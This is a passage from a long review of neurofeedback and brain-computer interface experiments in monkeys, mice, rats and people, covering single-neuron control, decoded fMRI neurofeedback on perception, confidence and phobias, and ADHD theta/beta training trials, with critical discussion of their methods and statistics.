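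It is harder to tell whether the monkeys attended to the receptive field, which raised the firing, or raised the firing in some other way, which drew attention there. Changing activity in the frontal eye field can affect vision. In another experiment, Noudoost and Moore injected a drug into the area to block one type of dopamine receptor. Neurons in a visual area called V4 then responded more strongly, more selectively and more consistently to objects in the matching part of the visual field, much as they do when a monkey attends there. But the drug acted on many neurons, so the result doesn't show that raising the firing of a few would have the same effect.

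Schafer and Moore found that attention was related to voluntary changes in firing rate but not to spontaneous ones, which happen by chance. This makes it more likely that the monkeys were attending. If one neuron's rate were enough to direct attention, a rise from 20 to 25 spikes a second should improve the search whether it happened by chance or because the monkey was earning a reward. Since only the voluntary changes were related to attention, they probably involved many other neurons as well. An observer who knew only that neuron's firing rate therefore could not tell whether the monkey was attending.

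The results from the search task compare up trials with down trials, so they don't show whether raising the firing rate helped the monkeys search, lowering it made them search worse, or both. They also don't show whether the neurons' responses had changed after conditioning ended.

### Visual neurons conditioned in the dark

Activity in the visual cortex can earn rewards too, as in Neely and colleagues' experiment on the striatum. Jeon, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed by new skill*, also measured what the neurons responded to before and after training. They worked with the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. In each of four mice, they picked six neurons at random from those they could track reliably. The decoder expressed each neuron's activity as a number of standard deviations above its resting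 average, then added three of the neurons and subtracted the other three:

signal = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃) − (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

The signal controlled the pitch of a tone. If the signal reached a threshold within 10 seconds, the mouse could lick a spout for water. For example, a mouse could reach a threshold of 10 by raising P₁ to 9 and P₂ to 1 while the other four neurons stayed at zero. In practice, one of the positive neurons often supplied most of the signal.

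The researchers chose thresholds that would give each mouse a success rate of about 20 to 30 percent before learning. All four mice improved significantly within four to eight days of training, and their typical time to reach the threshold dropped from 4.0 to 2.9 seconds.

A trial started only once the mouse was still, and the researchers found no significant relation between running and success. General excitement would have raised activity in the negative neurons as well as the positive ones. The researchers also played one trained mouse's tones to another mouse whose neurons had no effect on the tone or the water. The six neurons they had picked in that mouse did not show the same improvement, so repeated exposure to the sounds and the apparatus can't explain the learning.

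The mice did the task in the dark, so they can't have activated the neurons by looking at something. They might have imagined a pattern, if mice can do that, and the experiment couldn't have detected it. But the simplest interpretation is that they produced the activity without the visual experience that normally goes with it.

### Did the visual neurons keep their tuning?

In the sessions outside the task, the mice passively viewed stripes in 12 orientations and 15 widths. A neuron's preferred orientation is the stripe angle it responds to most.

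| | Between two sessions before training | From before training to after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned neurons compared | 93 | 75 |
| Median change in preferred orientation | 4.6° | 4.6° |
| Range of the middle half of changes | 2.0° to 12.5° | 1.8° to 10.2° |
| Median change in the strongest response (estimated events per time bin) | −0.35 | −0.92 |

Training had no detectable effect on preferred orientation. During the task, however, 79 percent of the indirect neurons the researchers tracked were significantly more or less active at the moment of success than they had been in the first session. This looks like what Ganguly and Carmena found in the motor cortex, where two kinds of tuning coexisted.

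Most of the 75 neurons were indirect. The four mice had only 24 direct neurons in total, and the researchers had chosen them without requiring that they respond to stripes. About a quarter of all the neurons tracked across training were tuned well enough to compare. If the same was true of the direct neurons, only about six of them would be in the table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training didn't disturb the surrounding visual cortex, but weaker evidence about the direct neurons.

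A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. If training had added an independent shift of about 2° to each neuron, the median change would have risen only to about √(4.6² + 2²), or 5.0°. With changes as varied as those in the table, 75 neurons would probably not be enough to detect that increase.

Some things did change outside the task. The neurons' strongest responses weakened more across training than between the two earlier sessions. This difference was statistically significant, although the paper's introduction describes response strength as stable. Pairs of neurons also varied together more from trial to trial after training. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons' connections had changed in a way that lasted beyond the task.

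These changes didn't seem to reduce the information in the neurons. A computer could identify the orientation of the stripes from their activity about as accurately after training as before. However, the researchers compared accuracy in only four mice, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With four animals, this test can't give a p-value below 0.125, so it could not have shown a significant loss even if accuracy had dropped in every mouse. The researchers also did not test the mice's eyesight, and an accurate computer readout doesn't guarantee that the mice saw as well as before.

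For comparison, a second group of six mice learned an ordinary visual task, in which they ran past a virtual wall and licked for water when they saw vertical stripes but not slanted ones. Neurons that stayed tuned kept their preferred orientations about as well as in untrained mice. But across the whole population, fewer neurons preferred stripes at 90° (in the researchers' scheme), an orientation the mice had not seen in training. The researchers also trained a computer to identify the stripes' orientation from neural activity recorded before the mice were trained, then tested it on activity recorded 30 days later. Its accuracy dropped more than it did in untrained mice, while in the BCI mice the drop was within the untrained range.

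Learning to tell two patterns apart disturbed the visual cortex more than earning water by firing its neurons in the dark. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the ability to distinguish contexts protects existing function. The mice heard tones in the dark during the BCI task and saw stripes in silence during the test, so the two would have been easy to tell apart. If the mice had earned water for firing the neurons while looking at stripes, the neurons' tuning might have been less protected.

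### The same cursor, controlled or merely watched

In *The sensory representation of causally controlled objects*, Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel usually rewarded mice for activity in two small motor regions, each about 0.1 square millimetres, and examined activity in visual areas that the decoder did not use. The mice controlled a cursor, a visual pattern with eight possible positions. To earn soya milk, a mouse had to bring the cursor to the centre of its view within 30 seconds and hold it there for 0.3 seconds.

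Expert mice reached the target about 1.3 times a minute, compared with about 0.3 expected from spontaneous activity. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two regions mid-session, the mice recovered within minutes. The researchers also moved the cursor at random for three of the seven mice. Their success fell to chance, even though the old activity pattern would still have earned milk, so these three must have relied on seeing the cursor.

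Licking, saccades and running did not explain the mice's success. But Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel did not film the animals' bodies and acknowledge that they could have missed subtler movements. The control regions were mostly motor, so the mice could plausibly have activated them with small movements.

As the mice became skilled, several visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex became more active during the task. These areas were much less active when the mice passively watched a replay of the cursor's movements. The researchers recorded spikes in one of them, the anteromedial area, from 131 units while the mice controlled the cursor and 128 during replay. When the mice were in control, the units fired more when the cursor was at or near the target. At those positions, they fired more if the cursor had just moved towards the target than if it had moved away. Some mice also received rewards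 during the replay, so expecting a reward could not account for the difference between control and replay.

The response of this visual area to a cursor depends partly on whether the mouse is controlling it. This doesn't show that reward changed the neurons' tuning, because the electrode shifted between the two conditions, so the researchers recorded different units and could compare only the populations. The neurons may also have been responding to more than the sight of the cursor. When a mouse is in control, the preceding activity in its cortex moves the cursor to the target, and the units that fired most at the target also followed activity across the cortex most closely. During control, but not during the replay, a computer could predict the cursor's next position from the units' firing before the cursor appeared there. Some of the extra firing may therefore reflect the mouse's intention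 or expectation, as Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel acknowledge.

The experiment can't show whether the animals used a visual act to earn the reward, because the rewarded activity was mostly outside the visual areas. A separate group of mice, which heard a tone instead of seeing a cursor, learned to separate the activity of two visual regions, but how they did it is unknown.

### Places where the rat isn't

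The hippocampus, a brain structure essential for memory, contains place cells. Each fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and is usually quiet elsewhere. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats could deliberately produce the pattern of place-cell activity for a distant place.

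A rat ran on a ball surrounded by a virtual arena while the researchers recorded from its hippocampus. For about 40 minutes, it ran to a series of visible goals for a drink. The researchers used these runs to train a neural network to estimate the rat's location from its place cells every tenth of a second. The network's estimates explained 78 to 88 percent of the variation in the rat's true location. The researchers then disconnected the ball from the virtual arena, so that only hippocampal activity could move anything in it.

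In one task, the decoded location set the rat's own location in the arena. Three of four rats learned to reach the goals this way, in 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when running. Smoothing the decoder's output added a few seconds, so the rats' control was better than the comparison suggests. In the other task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and the decoded location moved an object, which the rat had to bring to the goal and keep there. The same three rats learned to do this, and the fourth failed at both tasks.

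Lai and colleagues shuffled the data to test two simpler explanations. When they swapped spikes between cells, the simulated journeys took much longer, so the rats couldn't have succeeded by raising or lowering activity in general. The times were also much longer when they kept the journeys but swapped the goals, so the rats were heading for particular goals rather than wandering through places at random.

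The rats were free to run and did so at first, but they did not need to. In 10 of the 161 trials of the first task they kept still, and they reached the goal efficiently in all 10. In the object task, the ball hardly moved during 38 periods of at least eight seconds, and in 34 of them the rat was moving the object to the goal or holding it there. The rats did usually turn to face the goal, which the harness allowed.

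These results support the idea that the rats were doing something like what the neurons normally serve, in this case thinking of a place. The activity that moved the rat or the object resembled the activity at the same location during running. In the first task, the match was about as close as between two runs. In the second, it was weaker over half a second but just as good over longer periods. The rats also needed little training, as one would expect if they were using an ability they already had. Lai and colleagues present sessions from between the second and the ninth for each rat.

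The match is only partly independent evidence, because the decoder had learned to recognise these patterns and a rat that produced something quite different would have been unlikely to move the object to the goal. The study did not include a fully independent test, which would measure behaviour that depends on thinking of the place, much like the visual search test in the monkeys. It also compared the rewarded activity only with activity recorded during earlier running, so it doesn't show whether the cells' place fields were the same afterwards.

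The visible goal could also have helped the rats, because some hippocampal neurons respond to the direction of a goal. In the first task, the view also changed to match the decoded location, which would help to activate the place cells for that location. The object task removes the changing view but keeps the visible goal. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* describes a later experiment in which no cue showed the rats the target. They earned rewards for activating the pattern for a place that the experimenters had chosen. They learned to do so, and switched to another place when the target changed. Several cells that normally fire together took part, which suggests that the rats were reactivating a memory of the place rather than merely driving a few cells.

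### Thinking of a person

Human subjects can report what they were thinking. In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, Cerf and colleagues (2010) worked with patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for medical reasons. Some neurons in this region, which includes the hippocampus, respond to pictures of one particular person or thing. According to Scientific American's *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*, the researchers showed each of 12 patients 110 familiar images and picked four for which they had found a neuron that responded.

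*An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a trial with pictures of the actors Jennifer Aniston and James Brolin. The patient briefly saw the target, say Aniston, then a mixture of both pictures, each at 50 percent visibility. The researchers asked the patient to bring out Aniston by thinking of her. Every tenth of a second, the computer made one picture clearer and the other fainter, based on the firing of the four neurons. The trial ended when one picture had completely replaced the other, or after 10 seconds.

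The patients had no earlier practice and worked for only about half an hour. They reached the target picture in 596 of 864 trials (69 percent), reached the other picture in 202 and ran out of time in 66. Of the trials that reached either picture, 75 percent ended with the target, compared with the 50 percent that would be expected if the pictures had changed at random.

In interviews afterwards, six of the 12 patients said they had focused on the person or thing in the target picture or on something closely related to it. The patients used no explicit movement strategy. These findings, together with the instructions, support the view that many of the patients fired the neuron by thinking of what it responds to. But a report after the session can't link a particular thought to a particular burst of firing, and the other six patients may have done something else.

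The decoder also leaves room for different solutions. With invented firing rates for the two most relevant neurons, the computer would make Aniston clearer in both of these cases:

| What happens | Aniston neuron | Brolin neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the trial | 5 | 5 |
| The patient thinks of Aniston | 12 | 5 |
| The patient ignores Brolin | 5 | 1 |

*Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* objects that, with only four neurons in the decoder, success simply means that the target's neuron became more active, the others became less active, or both. Christof Koch, whose group collaborated on the study, said in Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* that both happen, while the vast majority of neurons for other people and things stay as they were, but four neurons are too few to establish that last claim.

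The feedback could also have helped make the picture clearer. These neurons respond to the sight of a picture, so once Aniston's picture became slightly clearer, her neuron would probably have fired more, which would have made the picture clearer still. A patient might then need to influence the picture only at the start.

### A single neuron and a box

In *Volitional Control of Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Patel, Katz and colleagues (2020) linked the firing rate of one neuron in a memory area to the position of a box on a screen. All participants raised the neuron's firing rate when they tried to move the box. The 2021 journal version compares this with decades of research in which animals learned to control activity in motor areas.

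As the participants improved, the neuron's firing became less correlated with that of its neighbours. General excitement would tend to make the firing of many neurons rise and fall together, so the drop in correlation suggests control was fairly specific to the chosen neuron. But in the locked-in man, Kennedy and Cervantes reported that other units fired along with the chosen one.

Even so, the neuron's usual function is harder to study with a box than with Cerf and colleagues' pictures. If a neuron responds to Aniston and her picture grows clearer, the experimenter at least knows which thought to ask about. The box's position doesn't indicate what the participant was thinking. A participant could have moved it by recalling a person to whom the neuron responds, or by making the neuron fire in some way unrelated to its usual role. A higher firing rate and a weaker correlation with neighbouring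 cells are compatible with both. Patel and colleagues therefore give good evidence that people can control neurons in memory areas, but their result doesn't show whether memory was involved.

### Rewarding the firing without the act

In all of these experiments, the animal or person could earn the reward by performing the mental act that usually accompanies the neuron's activity. Fetz and Finocchio's monkey similarly contracted its biceps when it fired a cell, until the experimenters gave juice only for firing while the muscles were silent. Nobody did the same for attention or memory by rewarding neural activity only when the usual mental act was absent.

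An experimenter could reward high firing in a frontal eye field neuron only while the monkey was detecting faint changes on the side of the screen opposite the neuron's receptive field. If the monkey could keep the rate up while attending there, the neuron's firing would no longer reliably indicate where the monkey was attending. A patient could try to bring out Aniston's picture while describing a different person aloud. The mice have already fired visual cortex neurons with nothing to see, so it would be useful to test whether they then report a stripe that isn't there.

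Success in controlling one neuron is weaker evidence of what the subject was thinking than success in controlling a whole population, even if the subject controls both equally well. Many different patterns of brain activity can raise one neuron's firing, and some of them may have little to do with its usual function. Lai and colleagues' decoder required an appropriate pattern across many place cells, so their rats had fewer ways of moving the object without activating something close to the normal representation of the place.

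## Does rewarding a brain pattern in people change what they perceive or feel?

Small experiments suggest that rewarding a brain pattern can change what people see, their confidence and some of their automatic responses to feared things. There is much less evidence that it makes people feel less afraid. The experiments use decoded neurofeedback, in which a person in a brain scanner earns money for producing a target pattern of activity without knowing what the pattern stands for. The patients who brought out Jennifer Aniston's picture knew whom to think of, but here a deliberate thought about the target is a less likely explanation for any change in what the person sees or feels.

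### How decoded neurofeedback works

The method uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the rewarded pattern is far coarser than the firing of single cells. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, in *Conducting Decoded Neurofeedback Studies*, trace the approach to Fetz's 1969 experiment.

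Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, used it with ten people:

1. Each person looked at patches of stripes tilted at 10°, 70° or 130° while the scanner recorded the primary visual cortex (V1) and its neighbour V2. The researchers fitted a decoder that could tell the three orientations apart.
2. They picked one orientation at random as that person's target.
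3. In the neurofeedback trials, the screen showed no stripes. The researchers asked the person to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain", and the decoder calculated how likely the resulting pattern was to belong to the target orientation.
4. A green disc then appeared, and its size showed this likelihood. The person's bonus was proportional to the average size of the disc.
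5. Four people did this for five days and six people for ten days, with up to 180 trials a day. Nobody told them what the disc meant.

The decoder's weighted sums gave each orientation a score, which it then turned into a likelihood:

likelihood of target = e^(target's score) / sum of e^(score) over all three orientations

If the three scores are equal, the likelihood is 33 percent. If the other two scores are 0, the likelihood is 58 percent when the target's score is 1 and 79 percent when it is 2. The likelihood depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to all three is an output-null change. Scores of 0 for the target and −1 for each of the others also give 58 percent, so a person can enlarge the disc by making the pattern less like the other two orientations, without making it any more like the target.

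### Better vision for stripes that weren't there

The average likelihood was around chance during the first 30 trials, but it rose significantly above chance within the first day. After training, people were better at identifying the target orientation in visual noise, but no better at identifying the other two. The gain appeared at only one of the four noise levels that Shibata and colleagues tested. It was large at that level, about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the gains across the ten people. Practice on the two vision tests can't explain the result, because six other people who took only those tests didn't improve, and the trained group had just as much practice with the other two orientations.

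People who produced the pattern more successfully also improved more. The correlation between improvement and the likelihood summed over all trials was 0.87, but six people trained for twice as long as the others, which would have raised both their sums and their gains. The correlation with the average likelihood, 0.74, is therefore a better measure, though with only ten people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

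The researchers also checked whether people had worked out what the disc represented, and nobody's guess was close. When the researchers revealed that it represented one of the three orientations and asked people to pick theirs, the answers were no better than chance. The reported statistic fits a split of four, three and three, the most even split possible for ten answers. Most of them probably didn't know the target, although one or two could have.

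### Where did the learning happen?

Only activity in V1 and V2 affected the disc, but related patterns in other areas might have occurred at the same time and caused the improvement. Shibata and colleagues therefore tried to predict each trial's likelihood from activity in higher visual areas and in the parietal and frontal cortex. None of these areas accounted for more than 5 percent of the variation in likelihood, although the researchers' methods could detect orientation information there when people looked at real stripes. Scanner noise lowers these percentages, though, so other areas could still have contributed weakly.

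Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, argued that V1 and V2 need not have changed. Repeating a pattern there could have strengthened their connections to later areas such as V3 and V4, which would then have become better at picking the target orientation out of noise. He pointed out that V1 and V2 already produced the rewarded pattern before training, so the reward would reinforce that response rather than change it. In his simulated two-layer network, this kind of learning improved performance only for the repeated pattern, as in the real experiment.

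In *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues (2016) replied that activity in V3 and V4 should then have varied with activity in V1 and V2, which it hadn't. The objection is reasonable but relies on noisy measurements. They also argued that connections inside V1 and V2 could strengthen without any change in the pattern, and that the correlation between producing the pattern and improving was strong evidence that they had. But Huang's explanation predicts the same correlation, because people who produced the pattern more would also have given the later areas more to learn from.

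The experiment can't show whether the tuning of V1 and V2 changed, because the researchers scanned people looking at real stripes only before training, when they built the decoder. Scanning them again after training might have helped to settle this.

Huang also doubted that people could find the right pattern so quickly. The decoder used an average of 239 voxels. If each could go up or down independently, there would be about 9 × 10⁷¹ combinations, but people had at most 180 attempts a day. Shibata and colleagues answered that the voxels don't vary independently. Ten components accounted for about 60 percent of the variation during neurofeedback, whereas ten of 239 independent voxels would account for about 4 percent. The ten main components from the scans with real stripes also accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation during neurofeedback, when people saw no stripes.

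So people were probably searching a small set of familiar patterns, much like the monkeys whose activity stayed close to the intrinsic manifold. Some of the shared variation might not be neural, because head movements, breathing and shared blood vessels also affect many voxels at once. But the reply holds even if only part of the variation is neural, because even a fairly small number of shared patterns would make the search much easier than Huang assumed.

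His last point was that many different combinations of active neurons produce the same voxel pattern, which might be why nobody reported seeing stripes. Shibata and colleagues replied that activity during neurofeedback became more like the response to real stripes over the days of training. But this comparison was between voxel patterns, so it doesn't show that the same neurons were active. The improvement is better evidence because it was specific to one orientation, which is hard to explain unless at least some of the neurons involved in seeing that orientation took part.

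### Linking a pattern to what is on the screen

People rewarded for a brain pattern while looking at something may come to associate the pattern with what they see. Amano and colleagues tested this in 2016 by showing people black-and-white vertical stripes while rewarding a pattern in early visual areas that corresponded to red. After three days of training, people reported seeing red more often than green in colourless vertical stripes. The effect was still there three to five months later.

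The neurofeedback changed the response to vertical stripes, although the rewarded pattern represented a colour. An experimenter who tested only how people saw red things might have missed the effect.

The same approach can apparently affect preferences. The review *Neurofeedback* describes an experiment that trained some people towards liking initially neutral faces and others towards disliking them. Their preferences changed in the intended direction, but only for the faces used in training, so a general change in mood is an unlikely explanation.

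### More confident, but no more accurate

Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, tried to separate being right from feeling sure, which normally go together. Seventeen people judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers built decoders for high and low confidence in four regions of the frontal and parietal cortex. Ten people went on to neurofeedback. The researchers had excluded anyone whose confidence they couldn't decode well enough, so the results may not apply to people in general.

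Each of the ten participants had two days of training towards high confidence and two towards low confidence, at least a week apart. Half started with high and half with low. Dots also appeared during the training, so participants could have learned to associate them with the rewarded pattern.

| | High-confidence training | Low-confidence training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whose confidence moved as intended | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
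| Probability of so large an average change by chance (one-sided, adjusted) | 0.0009 | 0.047 |
| Correlation between success on the second day and change in confidence | 0.70 | 0.08 |

In the first week, high-confidence training raised the average confidence rating by about 0.4 points. Neither kind of training detectably changed accuracy on the dots. People earned similar amounts of money in both, so a bigger reward can't have made them more confident.

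The evidence is fairly good for an upward effect, given such a small experiment, but weak for a downward one. Training had less effect in the second week, so the researchers multiplied each person's second-week change by about 2.6 before averaging. This assumes that both kinds of training weakened by the same proportion, and it magnifies noise along with any real effect. Even with this adjustment, the drop was only just significant.

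The order of training also makes the second week's results harder to interpret. If someone's confidence rose in the first week and then drifted back down in the second, the drift would count as successful training, and so would an upward drift in someone whose confidence fell first. Most of the first week's change seems to have lasted until the second week began, which makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

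Cortese and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the training changed only how people reported their confidence and not how sure they felt, though they accept that this is hard to test. The buttons for each rating changed from trial to trial, so people can't have acquired a habit of pressing one of them. When asked which training they had received first, five people guessed correctly and four incorrectly. Confidence also rose mostly after wrong answers, whereas a general tendency to give higher ratings should have raised it after right answers too.

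That last result suggests that the training also made confidence less informative. People normally feel surer when they are right, but after high-confidence training, their ratings were a poorer guide to whether they had answered correctly. This didn't happen after low-confidence training, but the difference between the two was not significant, so the result is only a hint. If the effect is real, the reward strengthened the confidence signal while weakening its link to accuracy.

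As in the orientation experiment, the researchers checked whether other areas were responsible. Activity in visual areas predicted the rewarded patterns poorly, but the four rewarded regions predicted each other better. This is good evidence that the effect did not come through vision, but weaker evidence about which frontal or parietal region mattered. The researchers suggest a further test in which people combine the dots with another cue. Someone who really feels surer about the dots should give them more weight.

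### A category that didn't exist before

All these experiments rewarded a pattern that people already produced when they saw or felt something. In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024), Iordan and colleagues instead tried to create a new distinction.

In *Using Closed-Loop Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback to Induce Neural Plasticity and Influence Perception*, Iordan, Ritvo and colleagues (2019) generated artificial shapes, because people have decades of experience sorting familiar objects into categories. They made each shape by adding together seven waves of different frequencies. Changing the height of one wave changes the outline gradually, so the shapes vary along seven dimensions and have no obvious dividing point. The researchers chose a category boundary at random, and people could not tell from the shapes alone where it lay.

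During training, a shape wobbled on the screen and people tried to make it stop. The feedback depended on whether their brain activity was more like the activity for shapes on the same side of the boundary as the one on screen than the activity for shapes on the other side. The researchers left early visual areas out of this calculation, so the reward couldn't depend on how those areas represented simple features of the outline.

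If the training created a category, people should switch more abruptly from one answer to the other as a shape crosses the boundary. In *KL-Evidence*, Iordan, Ritvo and colleagues (2017) had predicted this for the trained dimension but not for untrained ones. After training, people showed biases for the new categories in their behaviour and brain activity, but not for comparison categories. The University of Rochester describes the work as the first demonstration that such a method can teach people new visual categories.

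People might also have learned the category by seeing which shapes wobbled less. Brain activity depends partly on the shape a person is looking at, so shapes far from the boundary may have wobbled less on average than shapes close to it. The disc in Shibata and colleagues' experiment gave no such clue, because there were no stripes to compare it with. To rule out this explanation, researchers could show the same shapes and wobbles to people whose own brain activity doesn't affect the wobble.

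### Rewarding the pattern for something frightening

In 2016, Koizumi and colleagues taught people to fear two visual stimuli, then rewarded them for producing the brain pattern for one of these. According to *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, this significantly reduced people's physiological fear response when they next saw that stimulus. One might have expected their fear to increase, since producing the pattern could make them think about the stimulus more.

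One explanation is that the money in this experiment both makes the pattern more frequent and pairs it with something pleasant, much as a child might get over a fear of dogs if given a biscuit whenever a dog appeared. The pattern would still correspond to the same stimulus, but the response to it would change. Or repeating the pattern safely may be enough, as in exposure therapy, where patients face the thing they fear until the fear subsides.

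Koizumi and colleagues' procedure is hard to use with patients. In a laboratory, researchers can record the brain pattern for a stimulus before they make the stimulus frightening. A person with a spider phobia is already afraid, so recording the pattern would mean repeatedly showing them spiders, which the treatment is supposed to avoid.

Cushing, Lau and colleagues, in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, solved this by inferring the pattern from other people's brain activity. Twenty-two people without phobias looked at 3,600 images of animals and objects. The patients looked at the same set without the animals they feared. The researchers used the images both groups had seen to work out how activity in one brain corresponded to activity in another. They could then estimate the pattern that a feared animal, such as a spider, would produce in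 a patient's visual cortex without showing the patient that animal.

Every patient had at least two animal phobias. A computer picked one as the target and another as the control, and neither the patients nor the staff who ran the sessions knew which was which. The patients had one, three or five days of neurofeedback.

Participants tried many strategies, including thinking about their families, imagining exercise and doing mental arithmetic. None reported thinking about the target or control animal, and afterwards they couldn't guess which one the researchers had targeted. A strategy that seemed to work often seemed to fail later. This makes conscious re-aiming unlikely, but leaves open how they produced the pattern. The decoder for the target animal gave much higher scores than the decoder for the control animal, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gap existed before any learning.

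The planned sample was 30, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment and the researchers could analyse only 18 patients for the main outcome. This was the response of the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in reacting to threats:

| Average before and after training | Target animal | Control animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amygdala response to pictures | 0.50, then −0.10 | 0.31, then −0.13 |
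| Reported fear | 3.63, then 3.87 | 4.20, then 4.28 |
| Time to judge the animal's size (seconds) | 1.00, then 0.93 | 1.01, then 0.96 |

The amygdala's response fell significantly more for the target than for the control animal (p = 0.033). But the response to the control animal fell by nearly three quarters as much, so most of the drop for the target probably came from something other than the reward for the target pattern, such as getting used to the pictures. The response to the target also started higher, though not significantly, and a measurement that is high by chance tends to fall the next time. After training, the amygdala responded about equally to both animals.

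Reported fear didn't change significantly for either the target or the control animal, although the averages rose slightly. Cushing and colleagues had predicted it would stay the same, because it hadn't changed in their earlier study of people without a diagnosed phobia. They suggest that the method may affect automatic responses more than the conscious feeling of fear, or that pictures of animals weren't frightening enough to reveal a change. The faster size judgements for the target animal are consistent with an effect on automatic responses, although the comparison with the control animal just missed significance (p = 0.055).

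A quieter amygdala is useful to patients only if it makes daily life easier, such as by letting them walk through a garden without panicking. The trial didn't test whether patients could approach the real animal, and it didn't follow up with them later. The researchers think the method could make exposure therapy easier to tolerate, which is plausible but still needs testing.

### Small studies from a few laboratories

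Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, say that only a few research groups have had the chance to run experiments like these. Amano, Koizumi and Shibata are among the paper's co-authors. Cushing and colleagues disclose that Mitsuo Kawato, who co-wrote most of the work described here, is an inventor on patents related to the method. Similar findings from overlapping teams are weaker support than the same number of independent replications would be, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The group has published its data, so others can at least check the analyses.

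Similar neurofeedback doesn't always work. Mennen, Nastase and colleagues played people an ambiguous story and rewarded brain activity that matched one of two interpretations. On average, this didn't change how people understood the story. People whose activity matched the assigned interpretation better were more likely to adopt it, but they might have leaned that way from the start. The interpretation of a story may be a harder target than the tilt of stripes, because a story gives people many reasons to prefer one reading.

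Researchers also can't yet say why some people learn and others don't. *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*, which combines data from five experiments, refers to the method's "proven effectiveness" but describes its causal mechanisms as poorly understood. "Proven" seems too strong for samples of 10 or 18 people. *DecNefLab* (Olza, Santana and Soto, 2025) describes a way to simulate decoded neurofeedback before paying for scanner time. Simulation could help researchers choose a better decoder or feedback rule, but only experiments with people can show whether perception changes.

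### Rewarding a sign of attention deficit

In clinical neurofeedback for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the rewarded signal is usually much simpler. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the combined electrical activity of very large numbers of neurons. Early studies found that children with ADHD tended to have relatively strong theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) and weak beta waves (roughly 13 to 20). A common treatment therefore rewards children for lowering their theta/beta ratio, in the hope that this will improve their attention.

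But a ratio associated with poor attention doesn't necessarily cause it. Later studies found a smaller and less consistent difference in the ratio between children with and without ADHD, so many children with the diagnosis don't have the sign.

A child can also lower the ratio in several ways. If theta power is 18 and beta power is 4, the ratio is 4.5. Reducing theta to 12 lowers it to 3, and so does raising beta to 6. Tensing the jaw or scalp muscles can add fast electrical activity to the recording, which might lower the measured ratio without any change in the brain. If theta and beta both double, the ratio stays the same, and so does the reward.

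In 2021 the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group reported a double-blind trial in 144 children aged 7 to 10. All had moderate or severe ADHD and a theta/beta ratio of at least 4.5, so they should have had the most to gain. Three fifths received real training. The rest saw feedback from EEGs recorded earlier, with signs of the child's own blinks and movements added to make it look real. The deception worked well. The main outcome was inattention as rated by parents and teachers.

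Children given real training and children given sham feedback both improved a great deal, by about 1.5 standard deviations. The groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.23 13 months later, a difference that could easily have been chance. Clinicians judged that 61 percent of the children with real training had responded, compared with 54 percent of those with sham feedback. Without the sham group, researchers would probably have concluded that the treatment was very effective. The improvement must have come from things both groups shared, such as regular attention from adults, practice at sitting still, the parents' hopes or the tendency of severe symptoms to ease with time.

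The one difference in favour of the real training was that those children needed significantly less medication at the 13-month follow-up. This deserves further study, but medication use wasn't the main outcome, and the ratings don't show a matching advantage in attention.

Did the ratio itself fall? The symptom ratings can't tell us, because two quite different failures would produce the same result:

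| Theta/beta ratio, compared with the sham group | Inattention, compared with the sham group | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls further | Falls further | Lowering the ratio may help |
| Falls further | Falls equally | The ratio changed, but it wasn't controlling attention |
| Falls equally or not at all | Falls equally | The training didn't change the ratio specifically |

If the children in a neurofeedback trial never learned to control the signal, a negative result is weak evidence about whether the ratio affects attention. Supporters of neurofeedback often call such trials unfair for this reason, but the result still counts against the treatment, because families pay for the training whether or not it lowers the ratio. To test the ratio's role fairly, researchers would measure it outside the sessions, before and after training, and check whether the children who lowered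 it most also became more attentive than sham-trained children with similar expectations.

A meta-analysis by Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues (2025) suggests that this trial's result was typical. It covered 38 randomised trials of several kinds of neurofeedback for ADHD, with 2,472 participants. Parents who know their child is receiving treatment may see an improvement that isn't there, so the main analysis used ratings by people who probably didn't know. In the 20 trials with such ratings, neurofeedback improved overall symptoms by only 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18.

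The result was somewhat better in the trials that used established training protocols, with an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.40). If that is a real effect, the average treated person would do better than about 58 percent of untreated people, instead of 50 percent. Because the estimate comes from a subset of the trials and the lower end of its interval is close to zero, it is not good evidence that those protocols work, but it is a reason to test them again.

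## How far do these findings carry over to an artificial network rewarded for its own readout?

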